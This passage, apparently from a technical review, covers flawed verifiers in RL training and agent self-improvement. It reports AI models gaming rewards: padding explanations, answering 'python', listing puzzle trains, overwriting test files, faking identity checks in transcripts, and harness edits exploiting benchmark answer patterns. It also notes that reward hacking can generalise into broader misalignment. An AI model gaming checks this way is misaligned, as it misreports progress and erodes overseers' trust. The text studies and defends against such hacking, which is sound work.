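| Language-model judge | 0.865 | 26 | 0.006 | Not reported |
| Coarse categories | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 | 0.027, 0.065 | 0.010, 0.019 |
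| Noise, 5% | 0.821 | 0 | 0.051 | 0.024, 0.001 |
| Outcome-only | 0.714 | 137 | 0.158 | 0.019, 0.094 |
| Recall-only | 0.692 | 75 | 0.179 | 0.122 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.678, 0.648 | 0 | 0.193, 0.223 | 0.018, 0.012 |
| Sufficiency proxy | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 | 0.204, 0.232 | 0.083, 0.093 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.641 | 0 | 0.230 | 0.071, 0.068 |

Neither the recall-only verifier nor the sufficiency proxy penalises irrelevant features, and the model learned to pad its explanations with them under both. At the end of training, the recall-only verifier gave a score of 0.974 when the true score was 0.692. In the second sufficiency run, the average number of cited features rose from 5.1 to 8.6 while the explanations became shorter, so monitoring for unusually long outputs would have missed the problem.

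The outcome-only verifier rewarded the right decision, which nearly every output already contained. All eight outputs in a group therefore usually got the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. The reward stayed at its maximum, so training looked successful even though the true score drifted slightly down.

The verifier with outdated rules did almost no harm, although its average scores late in training were 0.62 and 0.46 in the two runs, far below the true scores. It still ranked the outputs in a group almost correctly, and GRPO subtracts the group average, so an error that lowers every score equally has no effect. The coarse verifier, which couldn't tell related features apart, was nearly as safe, though its second run lost slightly more than the researchers had predicted.

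Training with the language-model judge did no measurable harm, even though the judge had scored the starting model's explanations at 0.884 when their true score was 0.731. Because of that gap, the researchers had informally expected the model to exploit the judge. An audit they ran after training found that the judge ranked explanations well, which would explain the result. This was a single run with one judge.

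In the original runs, 15% noise did about as much harm as the sufficiency proxy, so random errors aren't always harmless. This 15% isn't comparable with Plesner and colleagues' 15%, because it is the chance of misreading each of ten features. The verifier therefore misread at least one feature in about 80% of outputs (1 − 0.85¹⁰). One advantage of noise was that the verifier's score fell below the true score, so the reward didn't give a false impression of progress.

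The researchers fitted a simple formula to these losses:

loss ≈ k × selection error × share of steps with an update,

where selection error is how often the verifier prefers the worse of two outputs. The constant k was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, which score outputs too high on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or 0.207, and the actual loss was 0.204. The agreement isn't a prediction, because the researchers fitted the constants to these same runs.

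The constants did not replicate. Across ten replication runs on two model families, the sufficiency proxy caused a loss every time, but the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 originally. The researchers tested whether the adapter's size, its numerical precision or the precision of the model's weights explained the difference, and none did. The loss from 15% noise almost disappeared. Optimistic verifiers still did more damage per unit of selection error, 3.2 times as much compared with 2.3 times originally, but the interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5. The replication therefore supports the ordering of the verifiers better than any particular number.

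Training settings can also turn a mild verifier error into a collapse. An earlier recipe used twice the learning rate, groups of four, and no gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each update). Its run with 15% noise fell to a true score of 0.083. But one run trained on the exact score also collapsed, to 0.401, so the recipe was unstable even without verifier errors. Because several settings differed, the comparison can't isolate the effect of clipping.

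### Why the results differ

Random verifier errors tend to average out over many updates, but errors that repeat on the same outputs don't, and this difference accounts for much of the dispute. Rad and colleagues assume in their theory that every wrong output has the same chance of passing, and Plesner and colleagues drew new noise each time the model saw a problem. Neither setup represents a test suite that misses the same error every time, and Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled noise doesn't model persistent blind spots. Their 20% figure therefore doesn't show that a verifier is safe to train on if it always accepts a particular shortcut.

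But the distinction between fixed and random errors doesn't decide every case. Outdated rules and incomplete test suites cause fixed errors, and they did little harm, while random errors sometimes did a lot. *Checking the Checkers* cites experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random flips lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points. Those runs had a fixed length, a KL penalty and no limit on how much an update could change an output's probability. Restoring that limit recovered about 6 points in a short test, so part of the loss probably came from the training set-up.

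A consistent error also harms training only if the model can produce the output that the verifier wrongly rewards. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, the fall in accuracy tracked the product of how often the model used the trigger at the start and how much extra reward the trigger brought. When the verifier accepted the trigger only half the time, its use did not spread. A shortcut that passes half the time earns less than honest work once honest attempts pass more than half the time. The errors were planted, so the evidence for cause and effect is stronger than in most of the other studies.

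A model can become able to reach a verifier's errors during training, and Helff and colleagues' run looked healthy for its first 250 steps. They also tested released models on 1,000 puzzles. Olmo-3 32B never listed the trains, but Olmo-3.1 32B, which had the same training for longer, did so 13 times. GPT-5 mini did so 0, 32 and 84 times at low, medium and high reasoning effort. In the replication of *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, the sufficiency proxy did no measurable harm to a weak version of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, but the same model lost 0.087 after longer preparatory training. An audit that finds no shortcut in today's outputs therefore holds only for a limited time, which may be shorter for a more capable model.

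*Wrong the Same Way* proposed the remaining explanation, that damage depends on whether the same shortcut works across many tasks. Two more of the harmful cases fit it, since writing "python" and listing the trains both work on every task. But a shortcut that works on every task also earns reward more often, so a model has more chances to learn it. The language-model studies varied both together, so none can separate the effect of how many tasks a shortcut works on from the effect of how often it is rewarded. For models of practical size, the explanation is still a conjecture.

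The choice of model limits all these explanations, because evidence that a Qwen model tolerates noise is weak evidence about another model. *Checking the Checkers* found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. In one set of experiments it describes, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers still dispute the reason, but one possibility is that Qwen had already seen many of the problems. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with no rewards flipped. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped only 30%.

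### Accepted errors and rejected successes

Studies also disagree about which kind of error is worse. In Rad and colleagues' experiments, a verifier that mostly accepted wrong programs led to lower accuracy than one that mostly rejected correct programs, even though both had J = 0.3. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* reports that Mitsuhashi and colleagues found the opposite in *Quantifying empirical compute-supervision tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026). They added random errors of both kinds on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and rejecting correct answers did more damage than accepting wrong ones.

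Rad and colleagues' formula suggests one way to reconcile the two. The table compares two verifiers with J = 0.5. One accepts every correct output and half of the wrong ones, and the other rejects every wrong output and half of the correct ones. The figures are learning speed as a share of the speed with a perfect verifier.

| Agent's success rate | Accepted errors only | Rejected successes only |
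|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 69% |
| 50% | 58% | 58% |
| 90% | 69% | 30% |

When the agent usually fails, a verifier that accepts errors mixes its few real successes with many false ones. Rejecting successes does the same to the few real failures of an agent that usually succeeds. Rad and colleagues' model solved only about a fifth of its tasks even after clean training, so accepted errors should have hurt more than rejected successes, and they did. The formula would also predict Mitsuhashi and colleagues' result if their models already solved most of their problems. This is a hypothesis, and it assumes that the verifier's errors are random.

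Plesner and colleagues' experiment with unequal error rates can't show which kind of verifier error does more harm. For each group of attempts, one random draw decided whether every pass became a failure, and another decided whether every failure became a pass. If only one of these happened, all the attempts got the same reward and there was no update, while if both happened, the whole group was inverted. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the probability of either outcome, so the results would look the same whichever kind of error was worse. This reasoning doesn't apply to groups with a formatting penalty.

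The difference is clearer for consistent errors, because a wrongly accepted output can become the model's standard answer, while a wrongly rejected one only goes unrewarded. False rejections can still lower performance. *Checking the Checkers* describes training by Xu and colleagues in which the average score was 51.8 with an ordinary rule-based checker and 54.5 after they repaired its false rejections. If a verifier rejects correct answers across a whole type of task, the model can stop improving on that type. Models may also learn to avoid whatever the verifier rejects. One began answering in Chinese when the checker rejected correct answers in English.

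### Damage outside the training task

The losses described so far are all on the task that the verifier scores. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, studied whether cheating on the reward affects a model's other behaviour. *Wrong the Same Way* cites the work as evidence that reward hacking generalises into broader misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intend. If so, the accuracy lost on the training task understates the harm from reward hacking.

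*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* reports a narrower form of spread. The model trained on the sufficiency proxy was tested on 80 requests governed by five real access policies that it had never seen. It kept padding its lists, citing 96.5% of the needed features along with many irrelevant ones. Yet its combined score was 0.779, the highest of the six models tested, because the combined measure happened to favour long lists on these policies. Precision did not reveal the padding either, as it was 0.701 before training on the proxy and 0.702 after. The only clear difference was the unusually high share of needed features cited.

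### Error types and whether to train

The last column below is a judgement based on these experiments. It assumes a stable training recipe and regular reference checks on held-out outputs. The checks are needed because several kinds of verifier error produce the same rising reward.

| Error type | Sign during training | May training proceed? |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors, Youden's index clearly positive | Reward and true correctness both rise, but slowly | Yes, with a longer run and a short trial on the model in question |
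| Random errors, Youden's index near zero or negative | True correctness stays flat or falls | No |
| Scores too high or too low, but the ranking is right | A gap between reward and true score, while both move together | Yes |
| Scattered rejected successes | Slower progress and perhaps a lower endpoint | Yes, but repair them if it is cheap |
| Rejected successes across a whole type of task | No progress on that type, or the agent changes its style to avoid rejection | Not on that type until the verifier is repaired |
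| Reward already at its maximum | Most groups produce no update, and true correctness drifts | No; use a verifier that separates good outputs from better ones |
| Accepted errors that differ from task to task | Reward rises more than held-out accuracy | Yes, with audits, and without treating the reward as a measure of progress |
| A shortcut that works on many tasks and is within the agent's reach | Reward rises while true correctness stalls or falls, sometimes after a healthy start | No |
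| A verifier that the agent can edit | Test files change, and reward may jump suddenly | No |

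## Repairing the verifier and handling weights already trained on it

When a verifier accepts a shortcut that works on many tasks, the engineer has to repair the verifier before starting or resuming training. The engineer first collects errors that the verifier accepted, using the labelled sample, fuzzing and audits of earlier runs. The collection should also include rejected outputs, to show how often the verifier catches the same mistake.

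### Grouping and ranking the accepted errors

The first step is to group the errors by the missing check that let each one through. An engineer can find the missing check by adding checks one at a time to a copy of the verifier and rescoring the saved outputs each time. Ray did this with the three deliberately faulty verifiers from the fuzzing study.

| Verifier | Wrong outputs accepted at first | Wrong outputs still accepted after each added check |
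|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 100 of 120 | Marked final answer: 28; no contradictory answers: 28; tight numeric tolerance: 0 |
| Tool calls | 437 of 500 | Right tool: 374; right values: 187; no extra fields: 124; no duplicate fields: 62; nothing around the call: 0 |
| Code | 55 of 100 | Returned values only, no printed text: 26; hidden tests: 0 |

The order of the checks affects these counts. Rejecting contradictory answers removed no errors in mathematics, perhaps because the marker requirement had already eliminated them.

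The largest group isn't always the most urgent. *Wrong the Same Way* recommends finding out whether the wrong answers that the verifier accepts are ones that the model already gives across many tasks. A simple measure is the share of the model's mistakes of one kind that the verifier accepts. By the paper's rule, training tends to spread the mistake if this share exceeds the pass rate. Suppose a verifier passes 50% of a coding agent's outputs, and a labelled sample spread evenly over the tasks contains these mistakes:

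| Mistake | Times made | Times accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites the test file | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| Recognises the test inputs | 40 | 26 | 65% |
| Misses an edge case | 90 | 30 | 33% |

Missed edge cases are the most common error the verifier accepts, but the tests catch two thirds of them, so training should make them rarer. Overwriting the test file is rare but always works, so it is the first thing to patch.

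Counting the tasks on which the verifier accepts a mistake can understate the danger. In one of the paper's multiplication models, the verifier accepted a particular wrong answer on a quarter of the problems, but those problems accounted for 68% of the model's total probability of giving that answer. This weighted share is still only a rough guide, because it ignores how strongly training on one task affects another.

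### Checking the patch

After patching the most urgent group of errors, the engineer should remeasure the verifier on newly labelled outputs. The old sample isn't a fair test, because the engineer designed the patch to catch its errors.

Correct outputs also have to keep passing. *Veritas* describes a way to test this without waiting for new agent runs. Its researchers make small changes to a task's reference solution. Adding a harmless step, such as an extra database lookup, produces a correct variant that must pass. Leaving out a step or changing one value to a neighbouring one produces a near-miss that must fail. They then delete the verifier's checks one at a time. If no variant's verdict changes, the set of variants doesn't test that check and needs another case. They also run everything three times and disqualify the task if any verdict changes between runs.

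The researchers applied these tests to 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The official verifier passed all the tests on 89 tasks. On 33 others, it accepted at least one near-miss, and it caught an average of only 53% of the near-misses per task. On 23 tasks, it gave full marks to an agent that did nothing. It never rejected a correct variant, so every fault the variants exposed came from being too lenient.

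### Two patches that removed the same number of errors

*Wrong the Same Way* tested how much it matters which group of errors a patch removes. For each of its 64 multiplication problems, the verifier accepted two wrong answers, one common to all 64 problems and one specific to the problem. One patch removed the common answer, and the other removed the 64 specific ones. Each patch removed 64 accepted errors, so an audit that only counts errors would rate them equally. The researchers then trained the same starting model under each patched verifier and repeated the comparison ten times.

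| Learning rate | Advantage in true accuracy from removing the common answer | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8 points | 4 to 13 |
| 0.003 | 38 points | 22 to 55 |

At the higher rate, removing the common answer was better in nine of the ten comparisons. The verifier's reward ended at 0.973 or above with both patches at both rates, so the reward curve would not have shown which patch was worse.

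When the researchers gave each problem its own parameters, so that training on one couldn't affect another, the first patch still led by 6 points. They attribute this to the starting model, which gave one kind of wrong answer more often than the other. If the effects are additive, shared weights account for about 32 points of the 38-point gap at the higher learning rate but only 2 points of the 8-point gap at the lower one, and those 2 could be chance. The case for patching repeated mistakes first rests mainly on the result at the higher rate. But an engineer can't rely on a low rate for protection, because nobody knows in advance which rates are low enough for a large model.

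### Five kinds of repair

In a small study of 20 programs, Ray found that a verifier with only visible tests accepted all 16 wrong programs, partly because it also counted printed text as a correct result. A stricter version with hidden tests rejected all 16 and still accepted the four correct ones. For the login task, a hidden test could try a password of blanks. Such tests take little compute to run, but someone has to write them, and each can require something the task description doesn't mention. One Veritas authoring rule reduces this risk by making each check as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong. For instance, a test would check that the login function raises the right type of error, but not the wording of its message.

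**Differential testing** runs the agent's program and a second implementation on the same inputs and compares the results. For example, thousands of random usernames and passwords could go through both the repaired login function and an independently written one, without anyone working out the expected answers by hand. The main drawback is the need for a second implementation. The comparison will also wrongly reject a correct program if the task allows two behaviours and the implementations chose differently, and it will miss any bug they share.

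**Checks of intermediate steps.** A wrong procedure can produce a right final result. In an example from *Veritas*, an agent may issue a refund only after the customer has confirmed it. Checking such steps requires domain rules that the task text often leaves out, and those rules can reject a valid route that their author didn't foresee. The agent can also fake a step if the evidence is its own transcript. One generated verifier accepted a run because a date of birth appeared in the dialogue, although the database contained no record of an identity check. The Veritas system now relies on the database whenever both it and the transcript bear on a requirement.

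**Numeric thresholds for a judge.** A language-model judge told to fail "padded" explanations has to decide how much padding is too much. An instruction to fail any explanation with more than one irrelevant feature leaves less room for interpretation. This instruction is quick to write, but choosing the number requires labelled outputs, and the number may need to change with the judge model. The model being trained may also learn to include exactly one irrelevant feature, because the rule allows it.

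Suppose three judges each accept 15% of wrong outputs and reject 10% of right ones, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote would accept 6% of wrong outputs and reject 3% of right ones. Requiring all three to agree would accept only 0.3% of wrong outputs but reject 27% of right ones. Either rule takes three times as many judge calls. Real judges often make the same mistakes, and if all three err on the same outputs, both rules still accept 15% of wrong outputs. Adding another judge therefore protects less than adding a check that uses different evidence.

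### Verifiers that programs write

Writing and repairing a verifier for every task by hand is slow, and several groups have tried to automate it. The *Veritas* system gives a coding agent a task and its starting environment and asks for a verifier. The agent doesn't see a reference solution or any attempts at the task. It does get a list of the evidence the verifier will have when it runs, a library of 19,603 domain rules, and nine short rules for writing verifiers. An automatic probe then tests the verifier. If the verifier crashes or accepts a known-bad output, the agent gets one chance to rewrite it.

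The researchers compared the generated verifiers with official ones using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They counted a missing verdict as an error. All the systems in the table used the same language model.

| Benchmark | Veritas | Best of seven ordinary agent harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.69 |
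| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| TB-Science | 0.55 | 0.47 |

The advantage did not hold for every model. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own coding harness did better on the three benchmarks the researchers could compare.

Generated verifiers also tended to be too strict. On Terminal-Bench, those from Veritas accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Extra information made this worse when the agent lacked guidance on using it. Without the nine writing rules, agreement on τ²-bench fell from 0.79 to 0.25 because the agent wrote more checks, which rejected more correct work. The same agent with no additions reached 0.56. An engineer should therefore test a generated verifier on correct outputs before using it.

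The researchers also built a loop that edited Veritas itself. Before each trial, an automatic filter rejected any edit that named a task or benchmark or used vocabulary from a reference solution. The rule for keeping an edit became stricter over the 32 rounds.

| Rounds | Who proposed the edits | Rule for keeping an edit | Edits kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–11 | A language model | Average agreement on validation tasks rises, no benchmark gets worse, and regression checks pass | Two writing rules |
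| 12–25 | The researchers | The gain on a benchmark exceeds its usual noise, and a second run agrees | Two, each for a single benchmark |
| 26–32 | The researchers, except in round 26 | A significance test passes at the 5% level, then passes again on the pooled data after a second run that also improves | None |

The only two edits that apply to every benchmark were accepted under the loosest rule. If an edit has no real effect and each of the loop's four benchmarks is independently as likely to rise as to fall, the edit will improve all four by luck one time in 16. Among 11 such edits, at least one would do so about half the time. The two edits may still be useful, but the loop's own evidence for them is weak.

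### Verifiers that change along with the agent

In *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) revise a verifier while the agent works and leave all model weights fixed. Their verifier is a program that combines scores on several criteria. It finds one weakness in the agent's draft and guides a single revision. It then chooses between the two versions and decides whether the agent should remember the lesson.

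To compare verifiers, the researchers take a response and damage one property, for example by removing required content or adding an unsupported claim. A good verifier should prefer the original. They group the pairs of original and damaged responses by the kind of damage and rank each verifier by its accuracy on its worst group. A verifier that scores 95%, 90% and 40% on three groups therefore ranks below one that scores 70% on all three, even though the first has a higher average.

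A new verifier replaces the current one only if it meets three conditions:

- Its accuracy on its worst group is higher than the current verifier's.
- It wins more comparisons than it loses against the current verifier on pairs that played no part in selecting it.
- Its accuracy on every existing group stays within a fixed tolerance of the current verifier's.

If any comparison fails or can't be completed, the current verifier stays. In a story-writing test, two candidate verifiers chosen this way raised accuracy on the worst group from 38% and 46% to 100%. They also chose better between naturally written responses, increasing the gain from selection by 10.2 and 4.7 points.

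The effect on the agent was smaller. On a benchmark of difficult user requests, a larger language model preferred the full system's responses to those of the unaided agent 58.3% of the time, compared with 56.6% when the verifier stayed fixed. The judge came from the same Qwen family as the agent and the verifier, so all three may favor similar responses. Spreadsheet tasks with an exact checker give firmer evidence for the system as a whole. It solved 17 of 75 tasks and the unaided agent solved 13, though this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of revising the verifier.

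*When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises its rubric but leaves the decision on which harness edits to keep to the benchmark's own verifier. The rubric is a list of criteria for good agent behaviour, and a judge applies each one without knowing whether the run succeeded. The system rejects a new criterion if it rarely applies, misses the failed runs or flags successes and failures alike. It deactivates a criterion when the failures it detects disappear and can reactivate it if they return. The ten most useful criteria guide edits to the agent harness, but the system keeps an edit only if it raises the verifier's score on separate validation tasks.

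On tasks the system had never seen, the average score was 53.7% with a changing rubric, 45.8% with no rubric and 44.4% with the first rubric frozen. The unmodified agent scored 44.2%. Freezing the rubric eliminated nearly all of the gain, probably because edits kept targeting weaknesses the agent had already overcome.

### Who checks the new verifier

Each of these systems depends on a judgement that the loop can't rewrite. Veritas uses the official verdicts, but only on tasks that pass the researchers' variant tests. Chen and colleagues use the benchmark's score. Xu and colleagues assume that the undamaged response is the better one, and acknowledge that independent checks of those preferences would give a stronger test. They also warn that one mistaken judgement by their verifier can both let a harmful revision through and store a misleading lesson.

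If the official verifier is too lenient, a repair loop that treats its verdicts as the truth will reject a stricter, more accurate replacement, because it will count their disagreements as the replacement's errors. A person should therefore read the cases where the two verifiers disagree and keep a sample of human labels that the loop can't access.

None of the three projects trained model weights on its revised verifiers. Veritas hasn't yet run inside any self-improvement loop, and the other two systems change only text and code around a fixed model. An agent gets thousands of chances to find a verifier's remaining errors during weight training, but few when the choice is between a draft and one revision.

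### When to stop repairing

No verifier will be free of errors, so the engineer has to decide when to stop repairing it. The evidence on verifier errors supports stopping when the remaining errors are rare, differ from task to task, or require something the model can't yet do, and when the next repair would cost more than auditing. A shortcut that works on every task and that the model already uses needs a repair even if it is rare.

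An engineer can compare the time needed to repair the verifier with the extra auditing time the repair would save. Suppose the repair would take 16 hours of engineering, plus eight hours to label 100 fresh outputs. Without the repair, each training round needs 30 extra audited outputs at five minutes each, or 2.5 hours. The repair makes up for the time spent on it after about ten rounds. If only five rounds remain, auditing takes less time.

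Returns from repair can also fall quickly. In *Veritas*, the loop accepted no edits after round 4 on the benchmarks used for the results, although it ran for another 28 rounds. The stricter rules for keeping an edit may be part of the reason. A decision to stop repairing no longer holds once the model changes.

### Weights already trained on the flawed verifier

Repairing a verifier doesn't repair a model already trained with it. The engineer can restore a checkpoint from before the damage, filter the training data and retrain, or continue training under the repaired verifier.

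*Wrong the Same Way* offers only indirect evidence on whether a learned shortcut fades once it stops earning a reward. In the two-patch experiment, the starting model already gave the common wrong answer. After the patch removed that answer from the accepted answers, training at the lower rate raised true accuracy to 98.7%, so the habit did fade. But the researchers had planted it through supervised training and patched the verifier before reinforcement learning began. A shortcut strengthened by thousands of rewarded updates might be harder to remove, which the experiment doesn't test.

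The filter model of KL-regularised training gives a first estimate of whether restoring the old checkpoint helps. Suppose training on the flawed verifier left one shortcut for every three correct answers, the same ratio as at the start. The repaired verifier rejects the shortcut, so further training divides the ratio by exp(1/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the model at the start of that phase. The ratio ends at the same value whether this training starts from the old checkpoint or from the current weights. Restoring the old checkpoint would then not lower the ratio any further, and it would discard the legitimate progress made since.

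Restoring the old model helps when the hacked share has grown. In the multiplication experiment with one wrong answer common to all problems, that share rose from about 13% to 73% at a learning rate of 0.003. For a single task with those shares and β set to 0.25, training under a repaired verifier would leave wrong answers at about 5% of the combined total if it continued from the damaged model, and at 0.3% if it started from the old one. Lower values of β would reduce both percentages.

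Continuing to train the same weights may fail entirely if the shortcut has replaced most correct answers. When a verifier in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%. If every task had that success rate, about 95% of groups of eight answers would contain no correct answer, so they would produce no update under a repaired verifier.

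A KL penalty can also preserve the shortcut if its reference copy is the damaged model. If that model gives 75% correct answers and 25% shortcuts, and β is 1, the optimal policy under the repaired verifier would still produce 11% shortcuts. The reference copy should come from before the flawed training.

Another reason to restore an earlier checkpoint is that bad habits can spread beyond the training tasks. The model that learned to pad its explanations of access decisions also padded them for policies it had never seen. Further training with a repaired verifier corrects only the behaviour that the verifier scores, so bad habits elsewhere may survive. Restoring a clean checkpoint removes every change made since it was saved, including changes nobody has noticed.

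Filtering suits loops that train on saved outputs the verifier accepted. The engineer rescores the outputs with the repaired verifier, removes those that now fail and restores correct ones the old version rejected. Retraining should then start from a checkpoint that never saw the bad data. This avoids generating new outputs, but the repaired verifier has to be very accurate. Suppose 2,500 of 10,000 saved outputs are shortcuts and the repaired verifier still accepts 5% of them. The filtered set would contain 125 shortcuts among 7,625 outputs, or 1.6%. That is more than the 1.2% that was enough to seed cheating in two of Khalifa and colleagues' models.

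The choice therefore depends on measurements the engineer can make before training further. Running the reference check on outputs from the current model and several saved checkpoints, using the same tasks, will show when the hacked share began to rise. If the share never rose, correct answers are still common, and tests on other tasks find no new bad habits, it is reasonable to continue training under the repaired verifier. Otherwise, it is safer to restart from the last checkpoint before the rise, which may not be the first checkpoint. In the logic-puzzle run by Helff and colleagues, a checkpoint from around step 250, before the lenient and strict scores separated, would have kept much of the real progress.

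## Choosing between agent-harness edits and weight training

A loop with a sound verifier can improve its agent by editing the harness or by training the weights. Hebbar and colleagues built SIA to make this choice automatically. A language model called the Meta-Agent writes the first harness from the task description, and a task agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b attempts the tasks. Another model, the Feedback-Agent, then reads the harness code, the scores and the full transcripts, so it can detect problems such as a parser missing a correct answer. It either rewrites the harness or trains a small adapter for the task agent's model, but not both in the same step, and the task agent runs again.

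The Feedback-Agent can switch between harness edits and weight training at any step, but in all three reported tasks it started with harness edits and began training when the scores stopped rising.

| Task | First harness | Best earlier system | Harness edits only | Harness edits, then training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charge in Chinese criminal cases (LawBench), accuracy | 13.5% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
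| Writing a fast GPU kernel, runtime in microseconds | About 14,300 | 1,161 | 12,483 | 1,017 |
| Removing noise from single-cell gene data, score from 0 to 1 | 0.048 | 0.240 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Harness edits produced about two thirds of the total gain on the legal task and four fifths on the gene data. On the kernel task, they cut the runtime by only 13%, and training then cut the remaining runtime by 92%. Hebbar and colleagues conclude that the harness shapes how an agent searches, while training adds knowledge that no harness edit can supply.

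### What the SIA results leave open

The experiments support that conclusion less firmly than the scores suggest. Hebbar and colleagues never trained the weights with the original harness, so nobody knows how far training alone would have got or whether editing first made a difference. They also didn't give the two methods the same amount of compute. The kernel task is scored on the fastest program found, so a method that makes more attempts has an advantage even if the model learns nothing.

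A more serious problem with the legal result is that the training rewards may have come from the test cases. The benchmark has 5,332 training cases and 913 test cases, and Hebbar and colleagues say that all scores come from the test cases. But they also describe each training attempt as a script "executed against the test split". If that description is accurate, the 70.1% score measures performance on the same cases that supplied the rewards. Sampling error alone wouldn't explain a 20-point gain on 913 cases, but fitting the test cases could.

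On the gene data, the improvement after training came from two lines of code that rounded the results to whole numbers and removed negative ones. None of the harness edits had included this step. But a harness can contain those two lines, and they would work just as well with the original weights, so the Feedback-Agent had missed an improvement that didn't require training.

There is also little evidence for the automatic choice. The Feedback-Agent is an ordinary language model not trained for this decision, and it chose the same order every time, which an engineer could have written as a fixed rule. Hebbar and colleagues suggest training the Feedback-Agent on many tasks as future work.

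SIA also keeps the verifier fixed, so the Feedback-Agent can't choose to repair it. Suppose the tests for the login task reject correct patches unless the error message matches the expected wording. Harness edits would soon stop helping, and SIA would respond by training the model to guess that wording. If the tests accept a shortcut, training may preserve it, as the filter model predicts. Hebbar and colleagues warn that harness edits and weight updates can jointly overfit one verifier. Each changes the conditions the other works under, so the final harness and weights may score well together but do badly when either changes.

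### Harness edits that raised scores

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable results for harness editing. In it, a model edits the harness it runs in. The loop groups failed runs by cause and prompts the model for several small edits. It then tests each edit on two sets of tasks, and the model sees transcripts only from the first. The loop keeps any edit that raises the score on at least one set and lowers it on neither.

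| Model, on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Tasks with visible transcripts | Tasks with hidden transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.0% to 50.0% | 40.5% to 61.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 15.1% to 36.0% | 23.8% to 38.1% |
| GLM-5 | 47.7% to 57.0% | 42.9% to 57.1% |

On two other benchmarks, scores also rose on both sets for all three models. The edits addressed ordinary working habits. For MiniMax, they made the agent create required files earlier and leave unproductive loops sooner. For GLM-5, they kept environment settings from one shell command to the next.

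The second set isn't a clean test, though, because the loop uses its scores to choose which edits to keep. An edit with no effect will pass the rule one time in four if each score is as likely to rise as to fall. The set also appears to be small. All six percentages in the last column are multiples of 1/42, so a single run probably moves the score by 2.4 points. Measuring how much of the gain is real would require a held-out set that isn't used to choose edits.

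### Where the gains come from

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, developed a way to divide a gain into its sources. They compare the original and edited harnesses with two more versions. One is the original harness with as much computing per task as the edited one uses, for instance by taking a majority vote over ten attempts. The other is the edited harness with its shortcuts removed. An AI agent looks for the shortcuts and a person reviews its findings. The gain then splits into three parts:

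- **extra computing** = original with matched computing − original
- **shortcuts** = edited − edited without shortcuts
- **remainder** = edited without shortcuts − original with matched computing

On a test of creative association, one system's redesigned harness raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by 6.9 points. The original harness raised it by 5.1 points when given the same amount of compute, so the better design can account for at most 1.8 points. The design's contribution could be smaller because the reviewers may have missed some shortcuts.

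Ding and colleagues applied this method to three harness-editing systems, including Meta-Harness, in which a strong model rewrites harness code after reading earlier versions, their scores and their transcripts. The gain was larger than noise in 21 of the 25 combinations of system, model and benchmark. On average, shortcuts accounted for 54% of these gains and extra computing for 14%.

One example comes from LiveMath, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark. In 21 of the 35 questions used to edit the harness, one option stated that another was correct but that a stronger result could be proven. That option was right every time. All three systems found the pattern and instructed the agent to pick that option. The test questions had the same flaw, so a held-out score didn't expose it. With the edited harness, the smallest model correctly answered all 53 test questions that included such an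 option, but only 22 of the 71 that didn't.

On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, Meta-Harness expanded the harness for the same small model from 66 lines of code to 503, and the success rate on the tasks used for editing rose from 0 to 100%. However, the new harness never called the model. It used fixed rules, such as a list of the places where a tomato is likely to be. The stronger model that wrote the edits had supplied this knowledge, and the rules also worked on new games because those games came from the same templates. The program is good if the goal is only to play such games cheaply, but its success rate is not evidence that the small model became a better agent.

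Results were better on SWE-bench Verified, where the gains that exceeded noise had remainders of 54% to 100%. But even a remainder of 100% doesn't guarantee that a gain will carry over, since two of the models with 100% did worse on held-out tasks after the edits than before.

Choosing the final harness by its score on separate validation tasks raised the held-out score in 10 of 16 comparisons with Meta-Harness and lowered it in the other 6.

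### Comparing an edit with another attempt

A loop that tests five harnesses on every task also attempts each task five times. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether those attempts would have been just as useful without the harness edits. They gave each method five runs per task on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table shows the results averaged across Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

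| Method | No tests available, one final answer | Tests available, one final answer | Tests available, any of five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% | Not applicable |
| Independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Repeated revision of one solution | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| One harness edited for all tasks | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
| A separate harness edited for each task | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

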